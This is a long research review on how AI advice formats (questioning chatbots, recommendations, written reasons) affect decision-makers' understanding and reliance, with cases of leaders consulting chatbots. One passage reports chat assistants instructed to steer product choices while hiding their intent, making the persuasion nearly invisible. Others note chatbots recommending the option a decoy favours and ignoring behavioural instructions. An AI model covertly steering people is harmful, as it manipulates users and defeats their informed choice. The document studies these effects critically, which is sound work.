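Leading questions can help when the answer behind them is right. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. One group saw an AI's explanations, another saw the relevant information as questions, and a third had no help. The group shown questions was best at recognising flawed statements. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people want more information before they decided.

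The experiment measured people's decisions while they had the AI's help, and the AI was always right. Its questions came from the information behind its own verdicts, so they worked like hints. The minister can't tell from this result what would happen if a question hinted at a wrong answer.

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), reports a larger trial comparing a chatbot that asks questions with one that answers them. The participants were 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, and a second could consult a chatbot if they wished. The other two groups had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question. For one of these groups the chatbot answered freely, and for the other it had instructions to ask open questions and give no answers. It could still name common decision-making traps.

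Each task came in two versions that differed in a detail meant to trigger a known bias. The table shows how much that detail shifted people's answers, so smaller numbers mean less bias.

| Detail that changed | No AI | Chatbot that answers | Chatbot that asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy joined a list of magazine subscriptions (fall in the share choosing the cheapest) | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |
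| A club had already spent £300 on a hotel room, not £30 (rise in the share keeping it when a better room was free) | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| A taxi got stuck on the more reliable route (rise in the share choosing the other route next time) | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| People saw a random 50,000, not 100, before estimating daily births in the United States (rise in the median estimate) | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

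The chatbot that gave answers reduced three of the four biases and worsened the other, while the one that asked questions had no statistically significant effect on any of them.

The decoy was a print-only subscription at the same price as print and online together. BIT's own tests showed how the answering chatbot could increase the decoy's effect. The chatbot recognised the decoy and warned that it pushes people towards the combined subscription, but then called that subscription the most logical choice. A minister who asks a chatbot to check a list of options for tricks could likewise get a correct warning followed by a recommendation for the option the trick favours.

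The questioning chatbot had a clearer effect on people's answers to a moral dilemma. People judged whether it was acceptable to switch a runaway train onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and whether it was acceptable to push a man off a bridge to stop the train. Most people accept the first and reject the second. The gap between the two answers was about 14 percentage points smaller with the questioning chatbot. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice what the cases have in common. But more consistent answers aren't always better, because using a man's body to stop a train may be worse than switching a track.

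### Comments on a person's own plan

An AI can also ask people for their reasoning and then respond to it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 people, 18 of whom had experience investing in exchange-traded funds. Participants built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor and revised it twice, with a different AI tool each time. One tool recommended funds, while the other asked people to write out their plan and then inserted comments on its weak points.

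With the recommending tool, 45 per cent of people's trades came from the AI. With the commenting tool, 23 per cent of trades differed from their original plan. Investments became slightly better spread across countries with the commenting tool and across sectors with the recommending tool.

The tools differed more in how people felt about their choices. With recommendations, 86 per cent felt confident in their decisions, but 43 per cent were satisfied once they saw the results. With comments, both figures were 67 per cent. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the recommendations or felt less ownership of the choices. The sample is small, the prices were invented, and the researchers did no significance tests. They measured people's decisions and how people felt about them, but did not test how people invested afterwards without the AI.

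### Whether reasoning improves, and whether the improvement lasts

The study closest to a policy decision is Gousopoulos (2026), *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* It divided 270 secondary-school pupils into three groups, all of which studied how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with a chatbot that asked questions, pressed for evidence and refused to decide. Another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the third had ordinary lessons. Markers scored each pupil's written reasoning, not their choices, on seven steps, such as identifying who is affected and planning how to monitor the result.

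On a scale from 7 to 28, the chatbot group rose from 12.3 to 18.3, the group with printed questions from 12.7 to 17.3, and the ordinary class from 12.3 to 14.9. The group with printed questions, which investigated without AI, therefore made about 60 per cent of the chatbot group's extra gain over ordinary lessons. The chatbot's advantage over printed questions was largest in planning and monitoring, where pupils had started weakest.

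There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, so differences between teachers or classes could explain part of the gap. No group used a chatbot that gave answers. None of the 1,890 ratings fell between the first and last worksheets, although ordinary variation in pupils' work and in marking would normally lower a few. Pupils could use the chatbot only during lessons, so the final worksheets seem to show what pupils retained without it, but those worksheets came soon after the lessons ended.

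In a smaller study, *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), 65 pupils wrote essays with either a questioning chatbot or an ordinary educational one. Pupils with the questioning chatbot spent 56 per cent of the conversation discussing ideas, compared with 44 per cent for the others. About 40 per cent of pupils improved their essay scores, and gains were linked to carrying an idea from the conversation into the text. Good questions may therefore do little for a minister who leaves her draft decision unchanged after the chat.

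BIT tested whether the AI's effects lasted by giving everyone two new problems to solve without it, one with a decoy and one about money already spent. A few minutes with either kind of chatbot had no statistically significant effect on how people handled these problems. This is little evidence about lasting loss of skill, which would take much longer use to appear.

### Having to write down a reason

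The question can be as simple as "Why?", which software can ask without AI. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) randomly assigned students on a data science course to accept or reject an AI's suggestions, either with or without writing a reason for each decision. The 129 students in the main comparison had each written a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misused theory with made-up references.

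| | Choice only | Choice with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

The written reasons made students more selective without making them reject good advice, and their overall share of right decisions rose from about 58 to about 73 per cent. Most measures against over-reliance do worse, because people often start rejecting right answers along with wrong ones.

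The reasons students gave were often thin. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and one accepted the made-up references because "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the benefits the AI had claimed for its suggestion. Tao and colleagues can't tell why the requirement worked. It may have made students think about each suggestion, or just slowed them down. They measured whether students accepted or rejected suggestions, and did not test whether students judged AI advice better later.

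The minister could require her officials to write a sentence justifying each of the AI's main claims that they accept. This would take little effort and leave a record, but officials could ask a chatbot to write the sentences. She could check by asking one of them in a meeting to explain, without notes, why he accepted a particular claim.

### Time, irritation and doubt

Answering questions takes longer than reading an answer. In the investment study, people spent about 17 minutes with the commenting tool and 9 with the recommending one. One participant called writing out a plan "just annoying". Still, 10 of the 21 preferred the commenting tool, often because it left them room to think. Others complained that it told them nothing new.

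In BIT's trial, 94 per cent of people without AI finished attentively, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to use the answering chatbot and 65 per cent of those with the questioning one. Both chatbots raised the typical time from six minutes to almost ten, partly because people had to wait for responses. The people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and BIT warns that in the worst case this difference could shrink or reverse some of its results.

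Questions can also weaken a person's commitment to a plan. In a randomised trial reported in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), young adults who reflected on their careers with a chatbot ended up less committed to their plans than those who answered the same questions in a journal. The journal prompted them for each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when they hesitated. The repetition was linked to the added doubt, though the trial didn't establish that it was the cause. Doubt may be useful to a minister with a bad plan and three weeks left, but it is less useful the night before a deadline. The minister should be able to answer "not yet" without the chatbot asking again.

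Researchers also compared 17,930 turns of conversation with the chatbot's instructions and found that the chatbot followed the rules that someone could check, but none of the rules about how to behave. An instruction to "be neutral" may therefore achieve little. An instruction such as "Ask no more than six questions, and never ask me to decide" is easier to enforce.

### Steering with questions

If a series of questions leads a minister to a conclusion, she may think of it as her own. A chatbot can also adapt each question to her last answer. If nobody keeps the transcript, her officials will see only the conclusion.

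Nobody seems to have measured how well people notice steering by questions, but a shopping experiment gives a rough idea of how hidden persuasion works in conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes chat assistants told to steer people's product choices. When the assistants also had to hide their intent, the persuasion rate fell from about 61 to 41 per cent, but the persuasion became "nearly invisible" and so harder to resist knowingly. People who later learned that a chat assistant had manipulated them valued their choices less, but this did not happen when search results had steered them.

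The minister can first ask the chatbot which option it favours. She can ask for the source of any fact a question assumes, and she can ask for the opposite question. When the chatbot asks what she would do if companies moved abroad during a pause, for example, it should also ask what she would do if auditors missed a dangerous model. An official can later read the transcript and count, for each option, how many questions assume it would fail.

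### When a person needs answers first

Some questions waste a novice's time because she lacks the facts to answer them. People can't work out how many babies are born each day in the United States by reflecting on their values. When they had to estimate that number, the questioning chatbot left most of the bias in place, while the answering one nearly removed it, probably because people used the figure it gave them. BIT suggested that the questioning chatbot ask questions such as "What does your own experience tell you about this?", but a minister has no experience of training pauses. She needs to know how long it takes to restart training and whether the law lets her stop it, and an AI that responds to either with another question is withholding help.

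Values are different. No one else can tell the minister how many pauses she would accept to avoid one disaster, so an AI should ask her. Forecasts fall in between, so the AI can set out the evidence on whether agents evade monitoring, then ask what she concludes and what would change her mind.

The climate study fits this order, because all its pupils received the same data and case materials, and the chatbot's questions were an addition to these. *Thinking Assistants* (2023), which describes a chatbot that helps students choose research topics by asking questions, notes that the asker also needs to know the subject to ask good questions.

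Timing also matters for people who know the subject. In the investment study, people who were still forming their plans reported that comments helped them, while those with finished plans tended to dismiss the comments. Recommendations gave new ideas to more people than comments did (67 per cent compared with 52). The minister could therefore read the facts and options first, then get the AI's questions while she is still willing to change her mind.

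There seems to be no published test of question-led AI with government officials or experts on AI policy. The investors are one of the most similar groups tested, and they were managing an imaginary person's money. Software developers rated the tool in *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) at 4.7 out of 5 for helping them consider other perspectives on their designs, but the ratings don't show that the designs improved. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions to reduce over-reliance on AI but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. A ministry could start by trying a questioning chatbot on a decision it has already made, with officials who weren't involved the first time.

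## Measuring whether decision-makers still understand

A ministry that tries a questioning chatbot on an old decision needs a way to tell whether the chatbot helped its officials understand the decision better. Most standard measures of how people use AI advice record how far people followed it, but not whether they had good reasons to.

### The usual measures

In most experiments, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this design or a longer version of it in 20. Researchers calculate three common measures from it:

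- Agreement fraction (or agreement rate) = final decisions that match the AI's advice / all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions the person changed to match the AI / decisions on which the person first disagreed with it
- Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose two officials, Ford and Green, each answer 20 yes-or-no questions. Ford's first answers match the AI's on 18, and he changes nothing. Green's match on 12, and Green then switches to the AI's answer on six of the other eight. Both end up agreeing with the AI on 90 per cent of the questions, but Ford switched in none of the cases where he first disagreed, while Green switched in 75 per cent of them. This is why *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on whether people overrate their own competence, bases its measure of appropriate reliance only on cases where people first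 disagreed with the AI.

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves a numerical estimate toward advice. If the minister puts the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent, the AI estimates 60 and she moves to 50, her weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The formula gives no score when the advice matches her first estimate.

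People usually move about a third of the way from their own first judgment towards an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data on 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 per cent of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. With neutral descriptions, people also took more advice on subjective and uncertain questions than on factual ones. Chatbots came into wide use after this research was done, but if the same pattern holds for them, people may follow their advice most on the questions where it is hardest to check.

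The average weight people give to advice can also hide different habits. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who adopts the advice completely on 30 per cent of questions and ignores it on the rest. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of colours in a display, and most blended their estimates with the machine's.

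### Why they can't tell good reliance from bad

If researchers know the right answers, they can say whether Green was right to switch. Suppose the AI was right on five of the eight questions where Green first disagreed, and Green switched on four of those five and on two of the other three. Researchers would then calculate two further scores:

- Relative AI reliance, the share of cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched: 4 / 5 = 80 per cent.
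- Relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person didn't switch: 1 / 3 = 33 per cent.

Without the correct answers, researchers see only six switches out of eight, which they would also see if the AI had been right every time or wrong every time.

Weight of advice has the same problem. If the true chance of a disaster is 60 per cent, the minister's move from 20 to 50 cut her error from 40 points to 10. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the move created an error of 30 points. Her score is 0.75 either way, and nobody will ever learn the true chance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses weight of advice to study chatbots, but counts people as over-relying only if they took advice that didn't improve their answer, which requires knowing the correct answer.

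The measures also need a recommendation to compare people's choices with, which an options paper or a set of questions doesn't contain. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask how to classify someone who accepts a chatbot's argument for an option but doesn't choose that option. A trial that compared formats by agreement alone would therefore be unfair.

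Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes, such as whether people achieved their goals days or weeks later. This could work for writing software, but in AI governance, a year without a disaster is almost no evidence that a pause was right. Asking people how much they trust the AI is easier, but Raees and Papangelis note that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on it appropriately. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a study of how people prepare data for analysis, had to devise new measures of reliance because its task had no known right answer.

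### Five tests that need no right answer

Researchers can test strategic understanding without knowing which policy is best. They can compare a person's answers with her own reasons, with the AI's behaviour, or with a mistake the researchers planted.

The simplest test is to have decision-makers explain their choice without the AI's help. For example, a minister who chose audits over a pause closes the chatbot and has ten minutes to tell an official from another department why she chose audits, what the best case for a pause is, and what would change her mind. Two graders who don't know how the AI presented its advice then score her explanation, giving no points for which option she chose. Someone who has memorised the AI's summary could score well, so the official should ask about something the summary didn't cover. The test also underrates people who think well but explain badly.

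For the prediction test, researchers change one fact and ask the minister what the AI would now advise. In the pause decision, an AI that minimises expected loss would switch from a pause to audits if a pause cut the risk by a quarter instead of a half, but not if the pause cost 11 units instead of 10. They can check the minister's predictions by running the AI on each version. About half of the changes should alter the advice, because otherwise someone who always answers "no change" would score well.

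This test may measure knowledge of the AI's habits more than knowledge of the subject. A minister could predict that a chatbot will always favour audits without understanding anything about them. Researchers should therefore also ask her what she would choose herself after each change, and why. A chatbot's answers can also vary between runs, so researchers should drop any change that doesn't get a consistent answer.

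One way to check whether people notice wrong advice is to plant a flaw in a briefing. The briefing might count the cost of a pause twice, or claim that auditors can inspect models held abroad when the law says they can't. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. Participants also need some sound briefings, because a person who objects to everything will find every flaw. Signal detection measures, which take false alarms into account, can separate the ability to spot flaws from a tendency to object. But people who know they are being tested read more suspiciously than they would at work, and finding a wrong number doesn't show that they would notice a missing option.

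Researchers can test what a decision-maker has kept from the AI's advice by having her decide a new case weeks later, without the AI. For example, a minister might decide whether to drop an audit law in exchange for AI companies stopping training for three months. Graders score only her reasons. She can use her own notes, because the test measures understanding, not memory. Her answer will also reflect what she knew beforehand and anything she has read or heard since, so researchers need a score from before the experiment and a comparison group followed over the same weeks.

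In the last test, researchers take a brief that argues for audits and reverse only its conclusion, so that it presents the same evidence but ends with "choose pledges". Half the participants read the original and half read the altered version. If 80 per cent accept audits from the original and 30 per cent accept pledges from the altered one, most readers seem to be checking the conclusion against the evidence. If the figures are 80 and 75 per cent, most are probably following the conclusion. When the evidence is evenly balanced, though, accepting either conclusion may be reasonable, and some people will reject pledges because they distrust the companies, not because they noticed the mismatch. The test also works better for groups than for a single minister, because reading one version would affect how the minister judged the other.

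### Whether AI help weakens skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Sánchez reports that after AI came into routine use, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4 per cent of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. The data covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures without AI.

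According to The Hospitalist, once the four centres had the AI software, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. But the finding compares unaided procedures before and after the AI was introduced, so the random assignment doesn't rule out other changes over that time as a cause of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused it. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but unusually high rates also tend to move back towards the average anyway.

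Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They recorded how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
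| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

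The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because its estimates are imprecise. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish study found a fall in the odds of about 27 per cent, though the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors also had an average of about 17 months of ordinary practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year Japanese study in which unaided detection held up. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, had called that study a reassuring signal.

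Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence also applies poorly to the minister, because the doctors already had a skill and used it every week. She has never decided on a training pause, so she is more likely to never develop an understanding of the subject than to lose one.

An experiment on learning is therefore closer to her situation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group had finished the tasks only slightly faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain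 concepts tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

That last pattern may only show that more curious people ask for explanations, because participants chose how to use the AI. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered weeks later. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, and small experiments that do find an effect often overstate its size. Still, the experiment tested understanding directly, which few studies do. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance rarely measure loss of skill.

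### Feeling that one understands

People can also think they understand more than they do. In a 2024 article in Nature, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett described three illusions that AI tools could encourage in scientists. The minister could have all of them:

- Explanatory depth: she thinks she understands why audits would work because the AI's account of it was clear.
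- Exploratory breadth: she thinks she has considered every option, when she has considered only those the AI raised.
- Objectivity: she thinks the AI has no point of view, or represents every point of view.

The article presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how common these illusions are. The evidence from AI advice is suggestive at best. In the small investment study, people who got recommendations were much more likely to feel confident in their decisions than to be satisfied once they saw the results. Prices can move for reasons unrelated to understanding, so that gap doesn't prove an illusion.

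A quick, direct check is to have the minister rate her understanding from 1 to 7, explain her choice without help, and then rate her understanding again. If the rating drops from 6 to 3, her first rating was probably too high. Researchers can also compare her first rating with the graders' score. A format that raises people's ratings but not their scores would be worse than one that raises neither, because a minister who feels sure is less likely to ask for more evidence.

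### A trial of four formats

No published trial seems to have compared advice formats on AI governance with tests like these. A trial could compare a recommendation with reasons, an options paper that includes the present rules as an option, a map of cruxes, and questions from the AI. Every participant would first read the same page of facts, because questions are of little use without them. The same AI model would write all four formats from one analysis, and officials would check that all four contained the same evidence.

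1. Each participant decides a short case without AI and explains the choice, which gives a starting score.
2. The researchers randomly assign a format and one of three cases: the pause decision, a threshold for compulsory audits, or government review before a model's release.
3. After 45 minutes, the AI goes away. Participants choose, rate their understanding, explain the choice, and predict how the AI's advice would change after four changes of fact.
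4. Everyone reads two briefs on unrelated topics. One may contain a planted flaw, and the other may have a reversed conclusion. The researchers then reveal what they altered.
5. Six weeks later, everyone decides a new governance case without AI and explains the decision.

The researchers should commit in advance to using the graders' score in the last step as the main outcome, because five tests and six pairs of formats give 30 comparisons. Even if the formats made no difference, one or two of these would come out as significant by chance. The graders should include people who favour pauses and people who oppose them, so that the scoring doesn't reward one side's arguments.

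The number of people needed depends on d, the difference between two formats' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

people per format ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of 6 points is an effect size (d) of 0.3. Detecting it requires 16 / 0.09, or about 180 people per format and 720 across the four formats. An effect half that size would require four times as many people.

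If a quarter of the participants don't come back after six weeks, the trial has to start with 240 people per format, or 960 in total. If more drop out of one format than another, the comparison may be biased however many people start. If starting scores correlate with final scores at 0.6, adjusting for them cuts the number who need to finish by 36 per cent, from 180 to about 115 per format. The researchers would also need a fifth group without AI to learn whether any format is better than reading documents for the same length of time.

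### Who would take part

The understanding of senior officials matters most here, but probably no government has 720 of them making decisions about AI. They have little free time, many would miss a second session six weeks later, and some would worry that a poor score might leak. The sepsis experiment recruited 228 critical care doctors, but it could draw on a whole profession. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, and the average study had about 309 participants.

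The trial could use stand-ins for decision-makers. The table is based on 960 people giving three hours each. The rate for online volunteers is the one Love and colleagues paid, £3 for about 25 minutes. The other rates are rough guesses.

| Stand-ins | Pay per hour | Total pay | What the result could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers | £7.20 | about £21,000 | Knowledge of policy, and any stake in the decision |
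| Public policy students | £15 | about £43,000 | Experience of working under pressure |
| Mid-ranking officials and policy staff | £50 | £144,000 | Responsibility for the final decision |
| Retired senior officials | £150 | £432,000 | Current knowledge of AI, and there may not be 960 of them |

Grading adds to this. Three written explanations from each of 960 people, with two graders spending ten minutes on each, would take 960 hours.

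Mid-ranking officials are probably best for the main trial. They read and write briefs for a living, and a ministry could run the sessions as part of its training. Online volunteers are cheap enough for testing the cases and scoring beforehand, but a result from them alone would have the same weakness as most existing evidence.

A smaller study could still include senior officials if each used two formats on different cases, in random order. Comparing each person's scores under the two formats removes much of the variation between people. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, a study of about 90 officials could detect an effect of 0.3 between the formats, compared with 360 if each official used only one. But the delayed test would no longer work properly, because everyone would have used both formats by then. With only 20 officials, the study could reliably detect only effects of about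 0.6 or more, but it could still show whether senior officials miss the same planted flaws as the stand-ins.

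## Leaders who want a single answer

A senior official who can't spare an afternoon for a test of understanding probably can't spare one for an options paper and a map of cruxes either. Many leaders just want an adviser to tell them what to do, and some now ask a chatbot.

### The case for the bottom line

Relying on recommendations for routine decisions can give a leader more time to judge the hard ones herself. Suppose the minister makes 40 decisions a week and has ten hours to prepare for them. If she divides the time equally, each decision gets 15 minutes, which is too little to understand a hard one. If she instead takes a one-line recommendation on 36 routine decisions and spends five minutes on each, she has 105 minutes for each of the other four, which could include the pause decision.

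In a crisis, even a good brief can take too long to read. Suppose an hour of reading would raise her chance of choosing correctly from 70 to 80 per cent, and a wrong choice would do 30 units of damage. Reading would prevent 3 units of damage on average. If AI agents are inside hospital networks and each hour of delay adds 10 units, she should act on the recommendation at once. This argument doesn't apply to the pause decision, because she has 30 days, but an adviser who wants a quick verdict may call it an emergency anyway.

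The public also expects to see leaders decide. Companies can't plan and officials can't draft an order while a minister is still weighing her options. So she has good reason to announce one clear choice, but she doesn't need an adviser to make it for her.

Some advisers also present a balanced list of options because they have a firm view and would rather not defend it. Nobody can blame an adviser who lists five options for the one the minister picks. Asking "What would you do?" brings the adviser's view into the open. Lists also don't reliably lead to better choices, since the doctors in the sepsis experiment did at least as well with a single recommendation.

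The US Army's rules for correspondence require writers to put the main point first, which military writers call "bottom line up front". Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis at American intelligence agencies, similarly requires analysts to present a clear main message at the start. They must also explain how uncertain it is, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives.

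But the main message in an intelligence report is normally a judgment about the world, such as "AI agents will probably break into another company's network within six months". Intelligence analysts don't usually tell leaders which policy to choose. The directive is therefore a good model for giving a minister clear forecasts, but it doesn't show that advice such as "order a pause" should be presented to her in the same way.

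### "I asked Gemini"

On 21 October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited an answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini, in a public argument. The head of a new agency that investigates serious crimes had attended a cabinet meeting the day before. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president or his government. Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini". According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), Gemini had answered that keeping the agency's head out of cabinet meetings would contradict the law that puts the agency under the president's authority.

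His opponents then asked Gemini too. Kim Jae-won said it had warned that attendance could make the agency look less independent, and Yoon Sang-hyun said it had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared a similar warning and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

Na may be right about the question, but the answers don't contradict each other. Lee's answer was about who has legal authority over the agency, while his opponents' answers were about public trust. An agency can be under the president's authority and still look less independent if its head sits in on cabinet meetings. Heads of investigative agencies had customarily stayed away from these meetings, and the law on who supervises them doesn't settle whether that custom was wise.

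A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, as two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in an analysis described in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. If a chatbot calls attendance inappropriate in 30 per cent of its replies, a politician who asks five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once, and can publish only that reply. Nobody has shown that Lee or his opponents did this, but readers can't rule it out from a single published answer.

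Lee said the next day that he had quoted Gemini to show that the criticism defied basic logic and facts, and that he hadn't needed it to tell him the answer. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee "only checked facts on laws with the AI" and had not asked it how to govern. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"* quotes Sung as saying the attendance reflected the president's own philosophy and will.

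Lee had been calling for such attendance since January, which supports his office's account. If the account is correct, Lee didn't defer to Gemini, but he did use its answer to persuade the public. A minister who posted "I asked an AI, and it chose audits" would be doing the same, and voters would learn little about why she chose them.

### Grok in the Oval Office

The American case rests on anonymous accounts. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes an October 2026 TIME report that President Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. According to an official who was there, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people celebrated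 in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

If the account is accurate, Trump concluded too much from one easy forecast. Maduro's unpopularity was well known, so suppose a good adviser would have made the same forecast 95 per cent of the time and a poor one 85 per cent. Someone who thought Grok equally likely to be good or poor should then have become only 53 per cent confident that it was good. The forecast also did not cover whether the operation was legal, what it would cost, or what would follow.

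On 28 October two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump to ask whether he was seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. They told him that the law requires the White House to preserve its staff's questions to chatbots and the answers (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They also objected that designers can manipulate their chatbots, and that Trump had consulted Grok about Venezuela without consulting Congress. The letter was partly campaign politics. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, notes that both men stood to chair powerful committees if their party won the House the following week.

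*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a White House official told Politico the administration preserves all the records the law requires. The article adds that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. When reporters asked Trump how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

The demand to preserve the questions is sensible, because the Korean dispute shows how much an answer can depend on them. The National Archives says agencies should keep AI exchanges they rely on in making decisions, but FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that each agency decides when an exchange counts as a record, so some of these exchanges may not be kept.

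Raskin and Garcia also asked whether AI companies can see what White House staff type or train models on it, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. Such access matters even more for AI governance, because a minister who asks a company's chatbot whether to halt that company's training may be revealing her plans to the company.

### Other politicians

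Other politicians describe more modest uses. In March 2025 New Scientist published the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department said that ChatGPT didn't replace the advice he got from officials.

As Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion, including on whether to do the complete opposite. US Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post that on long drives he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as Medicare. Before he became president, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

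Kristersson's question is the most useful of these because it makes the chatbot argue against whatever he already thinks. Tuberville's use is riskier. A chatbot can explain how Medicare works, but a senator on a long drive can't easily check the explanation.

### Whether a president can consult an oracle

After Lee's post, a Korean reporter interviewed Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and governance. She published her full answers in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). She argues that anyone who uses AI for a sensitive decision has to follow both the rules for using AI well and the separate rules for making sensitive decisions well.

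The reporter asked how anyone could tell whether a president was in control or just endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson answered that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use", and that the more powerful people are, the more they need a network around them that holds them to account. Researchers could test a president's understanding by asking for an explanation without notes, but nobody can make a president take the test, so questions from parliament and the press are the nearest substitute.

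Bryson thinks people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. When she used an AI-generated image in a talk, she showed the prompt and the name of the system. By that standard, Lee's openness was better than Trump's secrecy. She adds that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones its answer came from, so somebody has to open them and check whether they support the answer. When she can't easily get what she wants from AI, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. If the models disagreed, a leader would see that the first answer wasn't the only plausible one.

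### When the AI declines to choose

An AI could also refuse to give a leader a verdict. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people treat an adviser that sometimes gives no advice. They analyzed 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options. People chose first, then saw the AI's response and could change their minds. Nobody learned whether they had been right.

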